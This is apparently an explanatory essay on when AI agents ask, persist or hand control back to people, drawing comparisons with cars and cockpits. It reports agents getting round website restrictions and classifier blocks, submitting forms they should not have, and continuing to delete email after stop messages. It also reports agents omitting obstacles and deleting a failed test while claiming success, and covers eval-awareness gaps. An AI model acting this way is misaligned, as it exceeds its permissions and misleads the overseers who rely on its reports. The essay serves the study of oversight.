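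In three of the four conditions, reports that stated assumptions lost more quality than reports by agents that had noticed no gaps. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because agents mainly notice the worst gaps, where guessing is least likely to work. If so, a good time for an agent to ask is when it is about to write down an assumption.

The three agents were not the strongest available in late 2026, and nothing in their instructions suggested that a question might be incomplete. Telling a model to ask does not fully solve the problem. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models told to ask either did so for every query or asked vague questions that did not recover the missing information.

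Agents also differ in whether they tend to ask for too much clarification or too little. *LHAW* (2026) gave agents long tasks with information removed and let them question a simulated user. Another AI model then judged the questions. GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Google's Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. Across all models, agents asked for too little in 26% of trials with questions, and in 48% of those where the task failed. The most common fault was packing several questions into one.

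Training seems to help more than instructions. Li and colleagues reward a model for the information it gets from the user, which they measure as

gain = log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)

One reward trains the model how to ask by measuring how much the reply to its question increases the log probability of the correct answer, as calculated by a separate, unchanging model. If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is about 1.4 (using natural logarithms). If the question is vague and the reply raises the probability only to 0.25, the gain is about 0.2. A second reward trains the model when to ask, and is positive or negative depending on whether the query was ambiguous.

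*Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model for programming tasks to favour questions that affect the result and that the user can answer. A user who reports a broken web page, for example, may know what the page should look like but not which file is at fault, and the agent can find the file itself. The model matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% with an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

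An earlier experiment, *Ambig-SWE* (2025), also found that programming agents gained mainly from questions that led to usable answers. But all three programming and long-task experiments used simulated users, and the one in *Ambig-SWE* had the complete specification. Real people may be unavailable, answer wrongly, or not have decided yet, so the experiments probably overstate how much an agent would gain from asking a real user.

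### Obstacles that did not stop the agent

When an automated car cannot follow the lane markings, it has to hand over control or stop. An AI agent that meets an obstacle can often find another way round, and much of its usefulness comes from doing so. However, a limit that somebody set on purpose can look to the agent like a technical problem to solve, such as a broken link.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, for instance to reach data that required a fee or an access token. In others, it submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026)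 reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, which included the sentence "I may have information regarding this case."

Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but IANS reports that the company has since restricted some types of internet access for its models during testing. These cases are good evidence that a model cannot be the only safeguard against its own persistence. They don't show how often Claude persists, because Anthropic reports examples without saying how many obstacles Claude met in total.

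Claude Code's auto mode also has to balance persistence against asking the user. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude is supposed to look for another route, which saves the user an interruption if the new route is safe. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next. After three consecutive blocks or twenty in a session, Claude is supposed to stop trying and ask the user.

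OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra never tried to get round a refusal by Codex's automatic reviewer in an internal test, even when the task was otherwise impossible. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 0.29% of cases. In a harder test with an attractive but unauthorised target, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its permitted scope 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

Such tests may not predict everyday behaviour closely. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models they studied did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, for better or worse depending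 on whether the stated purpose was correct. The models' better behaviour in real use is reassuring, but a score that depends on the model's guess about a test's purpose can't safely be used to predict how often it will stop.

An agent can also fail to hand over control by finishing without reporting an obstacle. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. As with a silent failure in a car, the user gets no signal that there is a decision to make.

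Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the set. At that rate, someone who runs ten sessions a day would get such a report about once a week and would have no particular reason to doubt it.

### What a stop command has to reach

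A request to stop an AI agent, unlike a driver's brake pedal, which acts on one machine, may have to reach several programs, some on other computers.

| What is running | What the stop has to do | What happens if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The model | End the text it is writing and prevent the next tool call | The agent starts another action |
| A tool already at work | Cancel the command, on a remote server if necessary | A deletion or a payment continues after the agent has stopped |
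| Sub-agents, which the main agent has started to do parts of the task | Stop each of them, and anything they have started | They keep working with nobody directing them |
| Queued messages and scheduled jobs | Remove or suspend them | The work starts again later |

If a main agent has ten sub-agents that each act every six seconds, a stop command that reaches only the main agent leaves the sub-agents taking 100 actions a minute.

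The effect of a stop request also depends on whether it is a message or a control. A typed "stop" may reach the model only as text, which the model may not read until the current tool call has finished and may then misinterpret. A stop button in the harness can prevent the next tool call regardless of what the model would have written. OpenAI acknowledges a related problem, in which its earlier models sometimes treated a user's mid-task message as a new goal and lost track of the original request or its constraints. It says Astra is better at keeping track of both.

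One of the best-documented failures happened in February 2026, when an agent began deleting a user's email without her approval. The user, Summer Yue, worked on AI alignment at Meta. She had asked the agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own computers and instruct through a chat app. It had handled a small test inbox well for weeks before she used it on her real one.

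Yue repeatedly told the agent from her phone to stop, in increasingly blunt terms, but it kept deleting emails. She had to run to the computer and shut the program down by hand. According to Yue, the real inbox was too large for the model's working memory, so the harness condensed the earlier conversation into a summary, and the instruction to wait for approval was lost.

The evidence is Yue's account and the screenshots she posted, but they show that both safeguards failed. The approval requirement existed only as a sentence in the conversation, so it was lost when a summary left that sentence out. This could not have happened if the harness had enforced the requirement. Yue also sent her stop messages through the chat, where OpenClaw did not treat them as commands to end the run. OpenClaw had a dedicated stop command, just as the A300 at Nagoya had a disconnect button.

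Shortly afterwards, OpenClaw's developers made it recognise several ordinary phrases as stop commands when a user sends them alone, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". The NTSB had asked for the same remedy after Nagoya, an automatic system that yields to what people already do when they are alarmed. The phrase has to stand alone to prevent accidental triggering, which is also why a steering override needs a threshold. A user might write "please stop including attachments" without wanting the agent to shut down.

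Even a stop that halts everything can leave work unfinished. An agent that was moving 10,000 customer records to a new database may have moved 6,000 of them, so neither database is complete. The user needs to know this before doing anything else, just as the captain at Nagoya needed to know the position of the stabilizer. Some operations should therefore finish or reverse a small step before they stop. A two-second delay to complete one record is harmless, but an agent that can decide for itself how long to keep cleaning up has not really handed over control.

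### What carries over from cars and cockpits

The research on take-over times has little bearing on most agents, because a user who gets a question can read it, look at the files and answer hours later. An abrupt release of control doesn't matter much either, because a document stays as it is when an agent stops editing it, unlike a car, which leaves its lane within seconds if it stops steering.

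Some tasks get worse while an agent waits for a person, such as repairing a failed website, trading shares or finishing a database move that is halfway done. These tasks raise the same questions as automated driving, including how much notice the person needs and what the machine should do if nobody answers. Irreversible actions appear to be rare, at about 0.8% of tool calls through Anthropic's API according to the company's figures, so a developer could reserve the most demanding checks for a small part of an agent's work. But a single email to the wrong customer is also irreversible, so the agent would have to stop before sending it.

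The findings on attention carry over to agents much better, because they concern people rather than vehicles. The testers had as much time as they liked, but they approved dangerous commands because the prompts were frequent and almost always for harmless ones. Any detector that looks for rare events has this false-alarm problem. Pausing an agent does little harm, which makes the problem worse. A car designer has to limit take-over requests because each one disturbs the driver and may be dangerous, but an agent's designer can keep adding approval prompts with no visible harm until users stop reading them.

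Users of agents can also fall out of the loop. Someone who returns after 45 minutes to choose between two designs has not followed the work that led to them. They can take their time catching up, and the agent can explain in plain language what it has done and why, which tells them far more than a chime could. Koo and colleagues found that a spoken reason helped drivers, and a written account should help at least as much if it is true. The omitted obstacles and deleted tests show that sometimes it is not, and an agent, unlike a faulty altimeter, can write a persuasive explanation to go with its false report.

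Handover on request is difficult with an agent because the user may not recognise the danger, whereas the driver beside the lorry could see it through the windscreen. The user may see only a scrolling list of commands, many of them harder to judge than the position of a lorry, and the agent may run several in the time it takes to read one. Anthropic notes that programming is unusually easy to supervise because people can test code before they use it. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work may require as much expertise as doing it, so a user could have a working stop button but not know when to press it.
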